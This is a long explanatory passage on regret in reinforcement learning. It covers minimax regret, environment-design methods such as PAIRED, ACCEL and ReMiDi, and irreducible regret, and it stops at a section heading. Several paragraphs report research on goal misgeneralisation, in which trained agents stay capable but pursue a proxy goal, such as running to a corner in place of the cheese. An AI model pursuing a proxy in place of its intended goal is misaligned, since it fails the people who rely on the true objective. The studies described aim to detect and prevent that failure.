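# Cumulative regret and whether low regret means robustness

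## What regret measures over a finite horizon

Regret is the difference between the value an agent gets in an environment and the value the best policy would have got there. Cumulative regret adds up this loss over a period of time. It first appeared in work on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, later adopted it, and Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, call it a natural and widely accepted way to judge how efficiently an agent learns.

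Some researchers define a robust agent as one with low regret across many environments. Others think robustness is a different property, which low regret does not provide. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing which quantity people mean, because at least three different quantities are called regret, and they can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

### Agent, environment, policy, value

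At each step an agent takes an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. The response may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps over which reward counts, and the value of a policy is its expected total reward from a given point to the horizon.

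*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird choosing among three levers. Lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.9, lever 2 with probability 0.5 and lever 3 with probability 0.3. Over 100 steps, the best policy is to choose lever 1 every time, which yields 90 helpings of seeds on average. A bird that picks levers at random would average about 57, and one that sticks to lever 3 out of habit would average 30.

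Write V∗(T) for the value of the best policy over T steps and V^π(T) for the value of the policy π that the agent follows. Then

regret of π = V∗(T) − V^π(T).

The random bird has a regret of about 33, and the bird on lever 3 has a regret of 60.

The best policy in this formula is that of a bird that already knows how often each lever pays. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone et al., 2026) describes the standard of comparison as an omniscient agent that knows the environment in advance. (Other comparison policies exist, and they matter when the environment changes or reacts.) A real learner has to find the good lever first. Suppose it tries each lever ten times and then stays with whichever paid most often. In expectation, it loses 10 helpings by trying levers 2 and 3, and roughly another half a helping because the trials might mislead it. Even a sensible strategy like this has some regret,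 so it is unreasonable to demand zero regret from a learner, and most of the theory is about how slowly regret can be made to grow.

### Three quantities with one name

Much of the theory deals with Markov decision processes, environments in which the current state contains everything from the past that bears on the future. Let V∗ₜ(s) be the best achievable value from state s at step t up to the horizon, and V^πₜ(s) the value π achieves from there. Let Q∗ₜ(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s at step t and acting optimally afterwards.

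**Total regret** is the quantity already defined, V∗₁(s₁) − V^π₁(s₁). It involves one comparison, from the starting state.

The **summed value gap** repeats the comparison at every step, from the state the agent has reached, and adds up the results: Σₜ [V∗ₜ(sₜ) − V^πₜ(sₜ)]. He, Zhou and Gu (2020) define regret this way in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, and *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) adopts the same definition.

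The third quantity, the **summed action shortfall**, adds up the value lost through the agent's action at each step. The loss at step t is V∗ₜ(sₜ) − Q∗ₜ(sₜ, aₜ), assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) calls this difference the suboptimality gap.

Total regret and the summed action shortfall turn out to be equal in expectation. The reason is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any pair of policies. The lemma expresses the difference between two policies' values through advantages, an advantage being how much better an action is than what the reference policy would do in the same state. Kakade and Langford worked with discounted rewards. *Policy Optimization via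 Adv2* (2023) proves a finite-horizon version, and the argument is short. Suppose π takes action a in state s at step t, and split the value gap in two:

V∗ₜ(s) − V^πₜ(s) = [V∗ₜ(s) − Q∗ₜ(s, a)] + [Q∗ₜ(s, a) − V^πₜ(s)].

The first bracket is the action shortfall. In the second bracket both terms contain the same immediate reward, which cancels, and what remains is the expected value gap at the next state. Split that gap in the same way, and go on until the horizon, where no value is left to lose. The result is

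V∗₁(s₁) − V^π₁(s₁) = E[ Σₜ (V∗ₜ(sₜ) − Q∗ₜ(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

with the expectation taken over the states and actions that π produces. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses this identity to bound regret one action at a time. Where an environment has several optimal policies, *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) shows that any of them will do as the reference.

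The expectation in the identity includes only states that the agent visits, so terrible choices in states it never reaches do not add to its regret. Kakade and Langford also drew attention to the reverse reading. If the learner's policy is the reference, the weights come from the states that an optimal policy visits, which the learner may rarely see. An agent can therefore find almost nothing to improve in the states it usually visits and still be far from optimal.

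This equality does not hold for the summed value gap. The value gap at step t includes every shortfall from step t onwards, so the sum counts a shortfall at step 40 forty times. In expectation, the sum multiplies each step's shortfall by its step number.

Suppose, for example, that the horizon T is 100 steps and the best policy earns 1 per step. One agent does everything slightly wrong and earns 0.9 per step. A second makes a ruinous choice at step 1, after which no policy can earn anything. A third acts perfectly for 50 steps and makes the same ruinous choice at step 51.

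| Agent | Reward kept | Total regret | Summed value gap | Summed action shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 0.1 at every step | 90 | 10 | 505 | 10 |
| Ruins itself at step 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ruins itself at step 51 | 50 | 50 | 2,550 | 50 |

For the first agent, the value gap is 10 at step one, 9.9 at step two, and so on down to 0.1, which adds up to 505. For the second, it is 100 at step one and zero after that, because from step two onwards even the best policy would do no better. The agent that ruins itself at once is therefore ten times worse than the mildly careless one by total regret, but about five times better by summed value gap. The third agent's result is odder still, because it kept half the reward but its summed value gap is more than twenty-five times that of the agent that kept none.

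This measure comes from settings without a last step, where researchers discount the future. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, and the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Discounting limits the repeated counting, since the weights on any one loss add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). In *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Liu and Su (2020) define γ-regret, which sums (1 − γ)V∗ minus the reward collected over the states visited. They show that it differs from 1 − γ times the summed gap in discounted reward by at most 1/(1 − γ).

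This fixes the counting but still ranks the agent that ruins itself at step one above the mildly careless one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the best possible reward is always 1 per step. Over 100 steps, the careless agent has a γ-regret of 10, the same as its total regret, while the ruined agent has a γ-regret of only 1. This is because γ-regret compares the agent with the best policy starting from its current state, so the agent adds no more regret once it is in a state where no policy can do better. In a remark on their definition, He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may enter bad states in the first few steps and, with no restart, a regret guarantee is not enough to ensure that it learns a good policy. They regard this as the fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted environments.

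Even within this family, the definitions vary. Ji and Li compare V∗ at each step with the value of the agent's current policy held fixed from then on, while He and colleagues let the agent keep learning. Ji and Li note that no formal conversion between the two definitions exists, and they expect their own regret to be harder to keep low. Two papers can therefore report the same growth rate for the same kind of environment but mean different things. For an agent with a single run of T steps, total regret is the quantity that tracks what it lost, and the word "regret" alone is best kept for that.

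### How the horizon changes the verdict

Suppose an agent must choose once, at the start, between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 per step. Option B gives no reward for the first ten steps and 2 per step after that. After 15 steps, A's total reward is 15 and B's is 10. After 20 steps, both totals are 20. After 100 steps, A's total is 100 and B's is 180.

The regret of choosing A is zero for every horizon up to 20, then rises by 1 per step, reaching 80 at T = 100. The regret of choosing B rises to 10 at T = 10, falls back to zero at T = 20 and stays there. The agent's behaviour is the same throughout, but the horizon determines which choice counts as a mistake. Discounting has a similar but smoother effect, with B becoming the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.933.

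Liu and Su use a larger example of this kind to criticise the common practice of comparing a learner with the best average reward achievable in the very long run. Their environment has a poor region, with rewards between 0 and 1, and a rich region, with rewards between 2 and 3. N states separate the two regions, and passing through each one reduces the agent's total reward by 1. Crossing from the poor region to the rich one makes sense if T is much larger than N, but not if T is no larger than N. In the second case, the long-run comparison would still add at least 1 to the agent's regret for every step it stays in the poor region, although nothing it could do within T steps would have gained more reward.

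A claim of low regret is therefore incomplete without a stated horizon. This matters for robustness because people who want a robust agent often don't know how long it will run.

### Regret over chance, over environments and over episodes

The discussion so far has assumed one known environment. The main variants of regret differ in how they account for luck and for uncertainty about which environment is real.

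A learning algorithm's regret varies from run to run, partly by chance. *Expected regret* is the average over runs, while a *high-probability regret* bound holds in all but a small fraction δ of runs. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that an algorithm can satisfy a high-probability bound while its expected regret grows in proportion to the horizon T. For example, if one run in a hundred incurs the maximum regret at every step, the expected regret is at least a hundredth of the worst possible, but a bound that holds in 99 per cent of runs can exclude those runs.

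*Worst-case regret* is a policy's largest regret over a set of environments, and the minimax regret rule picks the policy that minimizes it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls that policy minimax optimal. *Bayesian regret* instead averages regret over the environments, weighting each by its prior probability.

Worst-case regret and Bayesian regret can favour different policies. Suppose a bird has two levers, one that gives a reward with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.5, and is 90 per cent sure that the left one is better. Over 100 steps, a bird that always chooses the left lever has a regret of 0 if it is right and 40 if it is wrong, so its worst-case regret is 40 and its Bayesian regret is 4. A bird that chooses by coin flip has a regret of 20 whichever lever is better. A bird that tries each lever ten times and then settles on one has a regret of about 4.6 in either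 case. Trying both levers first therefore gives a much lower worst-case regret than always choosing left, but a slightly higher Bayesian regret.

*Normalised regret* divides the loss by the best achievable value, so that environments with large and small stakes become comparable. In the 100-step example the careless agent has a normalised regret of 10 per cent and the agent ruined at step one has 100 per cent. The convenience has a price. Pay every agent a flat 9 extra per step, whatever it does. The ruined agent's regret is still 100, but the best achievable value is now 1,000, and its normalised regret drops to 10 per cent. A percentage of this sort means little unless the zero point of the reward means something. (Kakade and Langford use "normalised" for another operation, rescaling values by 1 − γ, in which the best achievable value plays no part.)

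Most published bounds concern an agent whose environment resets after each episode of H steps. Regret is the sum over K episodes of V∗₁ minus the value of the policy used in that episode, so each episode's total regret is counted once. The reset limits the loss from any one mistake. An agent that ruins itself at the first step of a 100-step episode loses at most 100, which is a thousandth of the reward available over a thousand episodes. Without the reset, the agent would lose all of that reward by making the same choice.

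Because regret adds up losses across episodes, a bound on it also does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, as Dann and colleagues point out. In their example of a drug treatment, a rare, grave complication and a frequent, minor side effect can contribute the same amount to the sum.

### Sublinear regret at a given T

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero. The usual example is a regret of √T after T steps, which is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

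The bird that tries each lever ten times and then commits has low regret at T = 100, but it does not meet this standard. It has a small fixed chance of having settled on the wrong lever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to T. To have sublinear expected regret whatever the levers pay, a learner must never entirely stop testing. Dann and colleagues show that in the simplest case, with two options, it must try each one infinitely often.

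The growth rate of regret doesn't determine how large regret is at a particular horizon, because it leaves out the constant factor. For example, linear regret of 0.01T is smaller than sublinear regret of 100√T until step 100 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed T, so a bound of 100√T rules out nothing in the first 10,000 steps.

The constants in actual theorems are often much larger. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) proved a bound on regret over T steps that grows as DS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors, for an environment with S states and A actions per state. D is the environment's diameter, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. With 100 states, five actions and a diameter of 20, the bound would drop below T only after 20 million steps, even if every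 hidden constant were 1. The bound from He and colleagues has explicit constants. For ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the first of its three terms is above 600 million before it is multiplied by its logarithmic factor, while the summed value gap that the bound limits can never exceed 10T.

Loose proofs explain part of this, and an agent may do far better than its theorem guarantees, but some of the difficulty is real. Liu and Su show that for every learning algorithm there is an environment with S states and A actions in which its expected γ-regret is at least T/20 for as long as T is no larger than SA. With 1,000 states and ten actions, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret during the first 10,000 steps. Their lower bound takes the √T form only after that.

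Ji and Li define an algorithm's burn-in time as the number of steps before it reaches its optimal regret rate. They report that one algorithm for episodic environments, with optimal regret in the long run, has a burn-in of S⁶A⁴H²⁸ steps. With ten states (S), two actions (A) and episodes of ten steps (H), that is about 10³⁵ steps. Their own algorithm, for discounted environments, has a burn-in that grows only linearly with SA but still depends on a high power of the effective horizon.

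The most recent advance is also asymptotic. Earlier methods for episodic environments came within logarithmic factors of the best possible rate, √(H³SAK). Those factors came from the bonus these methods add to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. Zamir and colleagues' algorithm shrinks the bonus as trials accumulate and is the first to reach the best possible rate. This settles a question about growth that had been open for years, but the theorem holds for sufficiently large K, so it is of little use to someone who plans to run an agent for fifty episodes.

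Average regret can also approach zero while an agent keeps failing at individual steps. An agent that fails completely at every perfect-square step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), losing 1 each time, has a regret of about √T after T steps, but it will still fail at step 1,000,000. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that an algorithm with sublinear regret may play suboptimal policies infinitely often.

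### Environments in which nothing can be won

If all three levers are broken, no policy gets any seeds. V∗(T) and V^π(T) are both zero, so every policy has zero regret and is optimal. Normalised regret is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Regret is also small whenever the stakes are low. An agent that gets 0 when the best policy gets 1 has a regret of 1, while an agent that gets 60 when the best policy gets 100 has a regret of 40.

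Regret separates losses caused by the agent's choices from losses the environment made unavoidable, which is often what one wants when judging an agent. A surgeon who loses a patient nobody could have saved has made no mistake. Adding a hundred hopeless environments to a set also leaves every policy's worst-case regret unchanged, so worst-case regret depends only on the environments where choices matter.

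The patient still dies, and a regret of zero does not show this. The same limitation explains the ruined agent's odd scores. After step one, that agent is in an unwinnable environment, so any measure that restarts the comparison from there will score it as faultless. Total regret avoids this error because it compares from the start, when the agent still had something to lose. But it cannot show the bad outcome of an agent whose position was hopeless from the start.

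### What people mean by robustness

Some researchers call an agent robust if it performs close to the best possible in every environment of some set. Low worst-case regret is very nearly the definition of robustness in this sense. Engineers who have to certify a system tend to want a guaranteed minimum level of performance, regardless of what the best policy might have achieved. Other people use the word to mean the ability to cope with situations that nobody specified in advance.

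Minimizing worst-case regret and maximizing worst-case reward can favor different policies. Consider two environments, an easy one where the best policy earns 100 and a hard one where it earns 20. One policy earns 95 in the easy environment and 10 in the hard one, so its regrets are 5 and 10. A more cautious policy earns 60 and 20, so its regrets are 40 and 0. The first policy suits someone who wants near-best performance in both environments, because its regret never exceeds 10. Someone who needs a guaranteed minimum reward would choose the second, which earns at least 20 in both. These figures can't show which policy would do better in a third environment that was left out of the comparison.

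## The view that low regret across many environments is robustness

People who define robustness by regret want to judge how well an agent acts, regardless of how much reward is available in its environment. They compare the agent with the best policy for the same environment, so that it isn't penalized when every policy would do badly or credited when an easy environment makes the reward high.

A bound on worst-case regret over a set of environments holds in every environment in the set. If an agent's regret is at most 10 in each environment, its average regret is at most 10 however often each one occurs. With such a bound, a designer who can list the environments the agent might meet has a guarantee on its average regret without knowing how likely each environment is.

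### Minimax regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces the minimax regret rule to a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard Savage.

| | Pays in environment 1 | Pays in environment 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Policy A is the best choice in environment 1, where B falls 5 short of it, and B is the best choice in environment 2, where A falls 3 short. The largest regret is 3 for A and 5 for B, so the rule picks A. (Maximin, which compares only the lowest payoffs, would pick B.) An agent that is allowed to randomise can do better by following A with probability 5/8 and B otherwise, which gives an expected regret of 1.875 in both environments.

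Under this rule, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose we add a policy C that scores 1 in environment 1 and 11 in environment 2. The largest regrets of A, B and C are now 9, 6 and 9, so the rule switches from A to B, although the scores of A and B have not changed. A defender can reply that if 11 was available in environment 2, then A's score of 2 there was worse than it first looked. That seems right to the extent that C was a real option for the agent, but it is less convincing if C could succeed only by knowing in advance which environment it was in.

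The usual alternative is to give each environment a probability and maximise average reward. Dennis and colleagues give an example in which this never selects the policy that always succeeds. There are five environments, and a reward of 75 or more counts as success. One policy earns 75 in all five. Five other policies each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one, which differs for each policy. Whatever probabilities the designer chooses, at least one of these risky policies averages 80 or more. Minimax regret selects the policy that always succeeds, because its regret is 25 in every environment, while each risky policy has a regret of 100 in the environment where it fails.

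One could object that the rewards in this example understate how bad failure is. If the reward for failing were −1,000, the reliable policy would do better under equal probabilities. But the designer would then have to get both the penalty and the probabilities roughly right, and much of the appeal of minimax regret is that it doesn't require this.

Dennis and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that every outcome is a success or a failure, that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either class, and that some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails where success is possible has regret there at least as large as the gap, so it cannot be the minimax-regret policy.

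Dennis later set out the designer's side of the argument at length in *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (2023), which treats a task description as a message from the designer to the system. By asking for low worst-case regret, the designer in effect tells the system that its policy is likely to incur a high loss, and avoids having to describe complicated features of the world in detail. Dennis concludes that a designer who reasons in probabilities may still do best to build an agent that does not reason that way. However, his worked example is closer to maximising worst-case reward than to minimising worst-case regret.

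### Defining a robust agent by a regret bound

Some recent theoretical work builds regret into the definition of a capable agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a decision after observing part of its environment. Something about the environment then changes, and the agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to retrain. If σ stands for the change, π_σ for the agent's policy after it, π*_σ for the best policy after it and U for the reward, the agent has adapted when

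E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ.

A robust agent satisfies this for every σ in a large set, with the same δ. The set consists of what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, and random mixtures of them. A local intervention replaces the value of a variable with some function of that value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or turning a yes into a no. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment, and has to judge each patient's risk well from the start, without experimenting on them.

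Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal and leave the environment alone. Their goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of steps or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent meets their definition if, for every goal of this kind,

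P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy achieves the goal).

This is a bound on normalised regret. If the best policy would succeed half the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. Because the bound corrects for difficulty, the agent doesn't have to succeed at all when a goal is impossible. However, if the best policy achieves a goal once in 1,000 attempts, the agent needs to achieve it only once in 1,250, so it can satisfy the definition while failing almost every time at the hardest goals. Both papers use their definitions to prove theorems about what such an agent must know.

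### Training on high-regret environments

Dennis and colleagues wanted a way to train agents with low worst-case regret when the designer has only partly described the environment. They call this problem unsupervised environment design. The designer leaves some features open, such as where the walls of a maze go, and a program fills them in during training. Filling them in at random, a method known as domain randomisation, seldom produces anything as structured as a corridor. A program that chooses them to minimise the agent's reward tends to produce mazes with no route to the goal, and the agent learns nothing from these.

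Their method, PAIRED, trains three learners together. One builds mazes, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The builder's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score, which estimates the protagonist's regret. The builder gets no reward for an impossible maze because both agents fail in it. If agents get more reward for solving a maze quickly, the builder does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the builder and the antagonist jointly respond as well as they can, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy.

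In the two hardest test mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 and 18 per cent of trials. Agents trained against a reward-minimising builder did so in 10 and 0 per cent, and agents trained on random mazes never did. This was a clear advance on the alternatives in 2020, but it was far from what the theorem describes, since PAIRED agents still failed in most of their attempts at both mazes, which were solvable.

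### An experiment on goal misgeneralisation

Low regret should also protect against goal misgeneralisation, a more worrying failure in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner might learn to look for cheese or to go to the corner. Its reward in training would be almost the same either way.

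*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies which training objectives allow the second outcome. The designer rewards the true goal, but the agent might learn a proxy goal instead. Rewards range from 0 to 1. A maze is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true reward more than C below the maximum. In the other mazes, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Distinguishing mazes make up a share α of the training mazes and a larger share β of the deployment mazes.

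The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average reward. Real training stops within some margin ε of the optimum. If α is no larger than ε, some policy within that margin is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true reward. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses no reward in ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, suppose one training maze in 1,000 is distinguishing, every deployment maze is, and C is 0.9. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average in training and more than 0.9 in deployment.

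The second theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best true reward in deployment, whatever the mix of mazes there. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can be optimal in every maze, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore in any mixture of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best under every mixture has a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. Under these assumptions, low worst-case regret is equivalent to near-optimal performance under every possible shift in the mix.

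The contrast between the two theorems is less dramatic than it looks. Getting within 0.001 of the best in every single maze is a much stricter requirement than getting within 0.001 of the best average, and using the same ε for both hides how much harder the stricter one may be to meet. The paper also assumes that training can include distinguishing mazes and that the reward in them is correct. Experiments are needed to show whether regret-based training helps in practice, and the paper reports a large set of them.

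They built three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid and gave each free square a 25 per cent chance of holding a wall. The table's last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing mazes at which agents trained by domain randomisation began to pursue the true goal.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
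| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10% |

In the third task, opening a chest used up a key. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense. The distinguishing mazes had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that tried to collect every key wasted time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with none and with only distinguishing mazes. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, PLR⊥ and ACCEL. PLR⊥, a version of prioritised level replay, samples random mazes, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those. ACCEL also makes edited copies of stored mazes. In the main experiments, the edits could move a wall or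 the mouse's starting point, but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

Each method ran with two measures of regret. One estimated regret as the highest score the agent had achieved in a maze minus its current average there. The other used an algorithm to compute the best possible score exactly. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million for Keys and Chests.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method led to the right goal when 1 per cent of the mazes were distinguishing, a tenth of what domain randomisation needed. ACCEL with exact regret still did so in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one maze in 100,000. PLR⊥ with estimated regret was the weakest regret-based combination overall. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary mazes and were good at reaching the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones.

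As expected, a mouse that ignores the cheese had high regret in mazes where the cheese was not where the mouse went, so these distinguishing mazes accumulated in the store and the mouse met them far more often than it would have by chance. When the share of distinguishing mazes was zero, the standard methods had none to store, and they failed. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese freely, it produced distinguishing mazes by itself and avoided the problem even when the share was zero. The theorem covers every maze in the designer's set, but training helps only if it can find the mazes that matter. Tests of individual agents with the cheese in 122 different positions also found some positions where an otherwise successful mouse did badly.

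Extra training time explains little of the regret-based methods' advantage, at least in Cheese on a Dish. These methods took about twice as long to run as domain randomisation because they had to try the agent out on candidate mazes, so the researchers also trained agents with domain randomisation for up to 1.5 billion steps in that task. With one distinguishing maze in 1,000, these agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish, but with fewer, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring them to the level that most regret-based methods reached in 200 million.

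In one contrary result, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely get a high score by luck in a maze with few chests, so the highest recorded score was well below the maximum possible and the estimated regret was too low. ACCEL's edits then made the bias worse by filling the store with copies of the wrong mazes. ACCEL did well when it used exact regret.

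### Estimating regret when nobody knows the best policy

Computing exact regret requires the best achievable reward, which nobody knows outside small puzzles. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examines the two most widely used estimates. MaxMC is the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in an environment minus the reward the agent predicts. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceed the agent's predictions and ignores shortfalls.

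Rutherford and colleagues used a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while sensing its surroundings with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 environments, spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and computed two estimates of regret for each, MaxMC and positive value loss. MaxMC rose slightly with the robot's success rate, though true regret should fall. Positive value loss was a little better at identifying environments that the robot solved only sometimes, but it was so noisy that many environments the robot had already mastered also scored highly. Methods that trained on high-scoring environments therefore spent much of their time on tasks from which the robot could learn nothing more. They suspect that the estimates are poor because the robot sees only part of its surroundings and so predicts its rewards badly.

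This is a serious problem for regret-based training in practice, but a much smaller one for the idea behind it. In the single-robot task, the researchers also ran a version with nearly exact regret, which sampled only solvable environments and scored each by the robot's failure rate. It did about as well as the best method they tested. Without the restriction to solvable environments, the same score favoured impossible ones and training went badly.

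The best practical method in their tests used *learnability* instead of regret to choose training environments. They define an environment's learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in that environment. Learnability is zero for environments the agent always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 for those it solves half the time. In the standard setting, their method tries the agent on 5,000 random environments, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability and draws half of the training environments from them.

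To test robustness, they sampled 10,000 solvable environments, found the ones where each agent did worst, and ran that agent on them again. In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar success rates over the full sample, but agents trained on learnability did clearly better in their worst environments. The best policy always succeeds in a solvable environment, so an agent's failure rate there is its regret, apart from any reward for speed. The test therefore comes close to measuring worst-case regret, and training on learnability lowered it more than training on estimates of regret did.

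Learnability applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and it gives a score of zero to any environment in which the agent always fails, even if the environment is solvable. A mouse that always ran to the corner and never touched the cheese would therefore get no extra training in the mazes that could correct it, whereas exact regret would rank those mazes highest. The mice trained in these experiments sometimes stumble on the cheese, so this flaw may not rule the method out, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

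Later papers have used regret, learnability, or both. *TRACED* (2025) proposes a new approximation of regret that accounts for how the environment moves from one state to the next, and combines it with a form of learnability. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret as the target, citing the guarantee that at equilibrium the agent solves every solvable environment. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead, arguing that exact regret is intractable in complex environments. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates machine learning research tasks, fairly summarizes the field by describing regret as the theoretically principled objective and learnability as the more empirically motivated one.

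### Regret that no policy can remove

Better estimates would expose a different weakness. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The reward is 1 for reaching it and −1 for going the wrong way. The best an agent can do is choose at random, which gives an average reward of 0. The best policy for each maze gets 1, so the agent's regret is 1 in both mazes, and no amount of training will reduce its worst-case regret below that. Beukman and colleagues call this irreducible regret.

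The environments could also include many ordinary mazes that the agent can learn to solve, each with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An agent that never solves any of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on each. Its largest regret is still 1, the lowest maximum possible, so it counts as a minimax regret agent. A program that selects environments by regret will keep presenting the T-mazes, where there is nothing to learn, and stop presenting the ordinary ones.

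The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids this problem only because the mouse can see the whole maze. They also prove a version for agents with a partial view, which guarantees a reward within ε + g of the best, rather than within ε. Here g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the regret that is unavoidable in deployment. When the set includes the T-mazes but deployment has only ordinary, solvable mazes, g is 1. If the best reward is 0.9, an agent that earns nothing still meets that guarantee.

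Beukman and colleagues showed the effect in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In one version, the agent can see which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 for that lever and −1 for any other. In the blind version, it cannot see the answer, and the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. Guessing blindly has an expected regret of about 19.7. An agent that always pulls a wrong lever when it can see the answer has a regret of only 2 there, so it can still be optimal under minimax regret, which considers only the highest regret. PLR⊥ with exact regret trained almost entirely on the blind version. It did as well as possible there, choosing correctly about once in 64 attempts, but failed when the answer was visible.

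The same thing happened with simulated walking robots when some environments required an arbitrary action that the robot could not know. After training with PLR⊥, a four-legged robot called Ant scored −50 on ordinary walking, compared with 257 after training with a method designed to avoid this problem. A two-legged robot scored 126 and 344 respectively.

These results complicate one of regret's main attractions, which is that hopeless environments do not weaken a worst-case bound. Adding a high-stakes guessing game to the set can make the guarantee worthless in every other environment, because the best policy for the game happens to choose the right answer and an agent that has to guess cannot match it. A milder form of this problem affects any agent that must learn what its environment is like. The bird that tries each of its levers before settling on one loses some reward that a better-informed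 bird would have kept, and minimax regret allows losses of the same size in environments where the bird had nothing to learn.

Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement of the rule. Their procedure first finds a minimax regret policy and identifies the environments the selecting program has settled on. It then fixes the policy's behaviour in every history that could arise in those environments, removes those environments from the set, and minimises the worst-case regret over the rest. This repeats until no environments are left. In the T-maze example, the agent learns in the first round to choose at random in the T-mazes. The ordinary mazes look different, so the agent can still learn them in the second round.

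They prove that each round preserves the original bound and never raises the worst-case regret over the remaining environments. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, solved the lever game perfectly whenever the answer was visible and did no worse than PLR⊥ when it was hidden. The result isn't always the best possible for the remaining environments, because behaviour fixed in earlier rounds can prevent it. The algorithm also has to know which histories are possible in which environments. In principle it could need as many rounds as there are environments, although the researchers stopped after a small number.

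Switching to learnability would not reliably solve the problem. An agent that chooses at random in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, which gives the mazes a learnability of 0.25, the highest possible score.

It is less clear how often irreducible regret causes trouble outside experiments designed to show it. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some, a single policy could do well in every environment. In others, they think the regret estimates were too inaccurate for training to get stuck, and they expect the problem to grow as the estimates improve.

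## The view that robustness means a guaranteed level of performance

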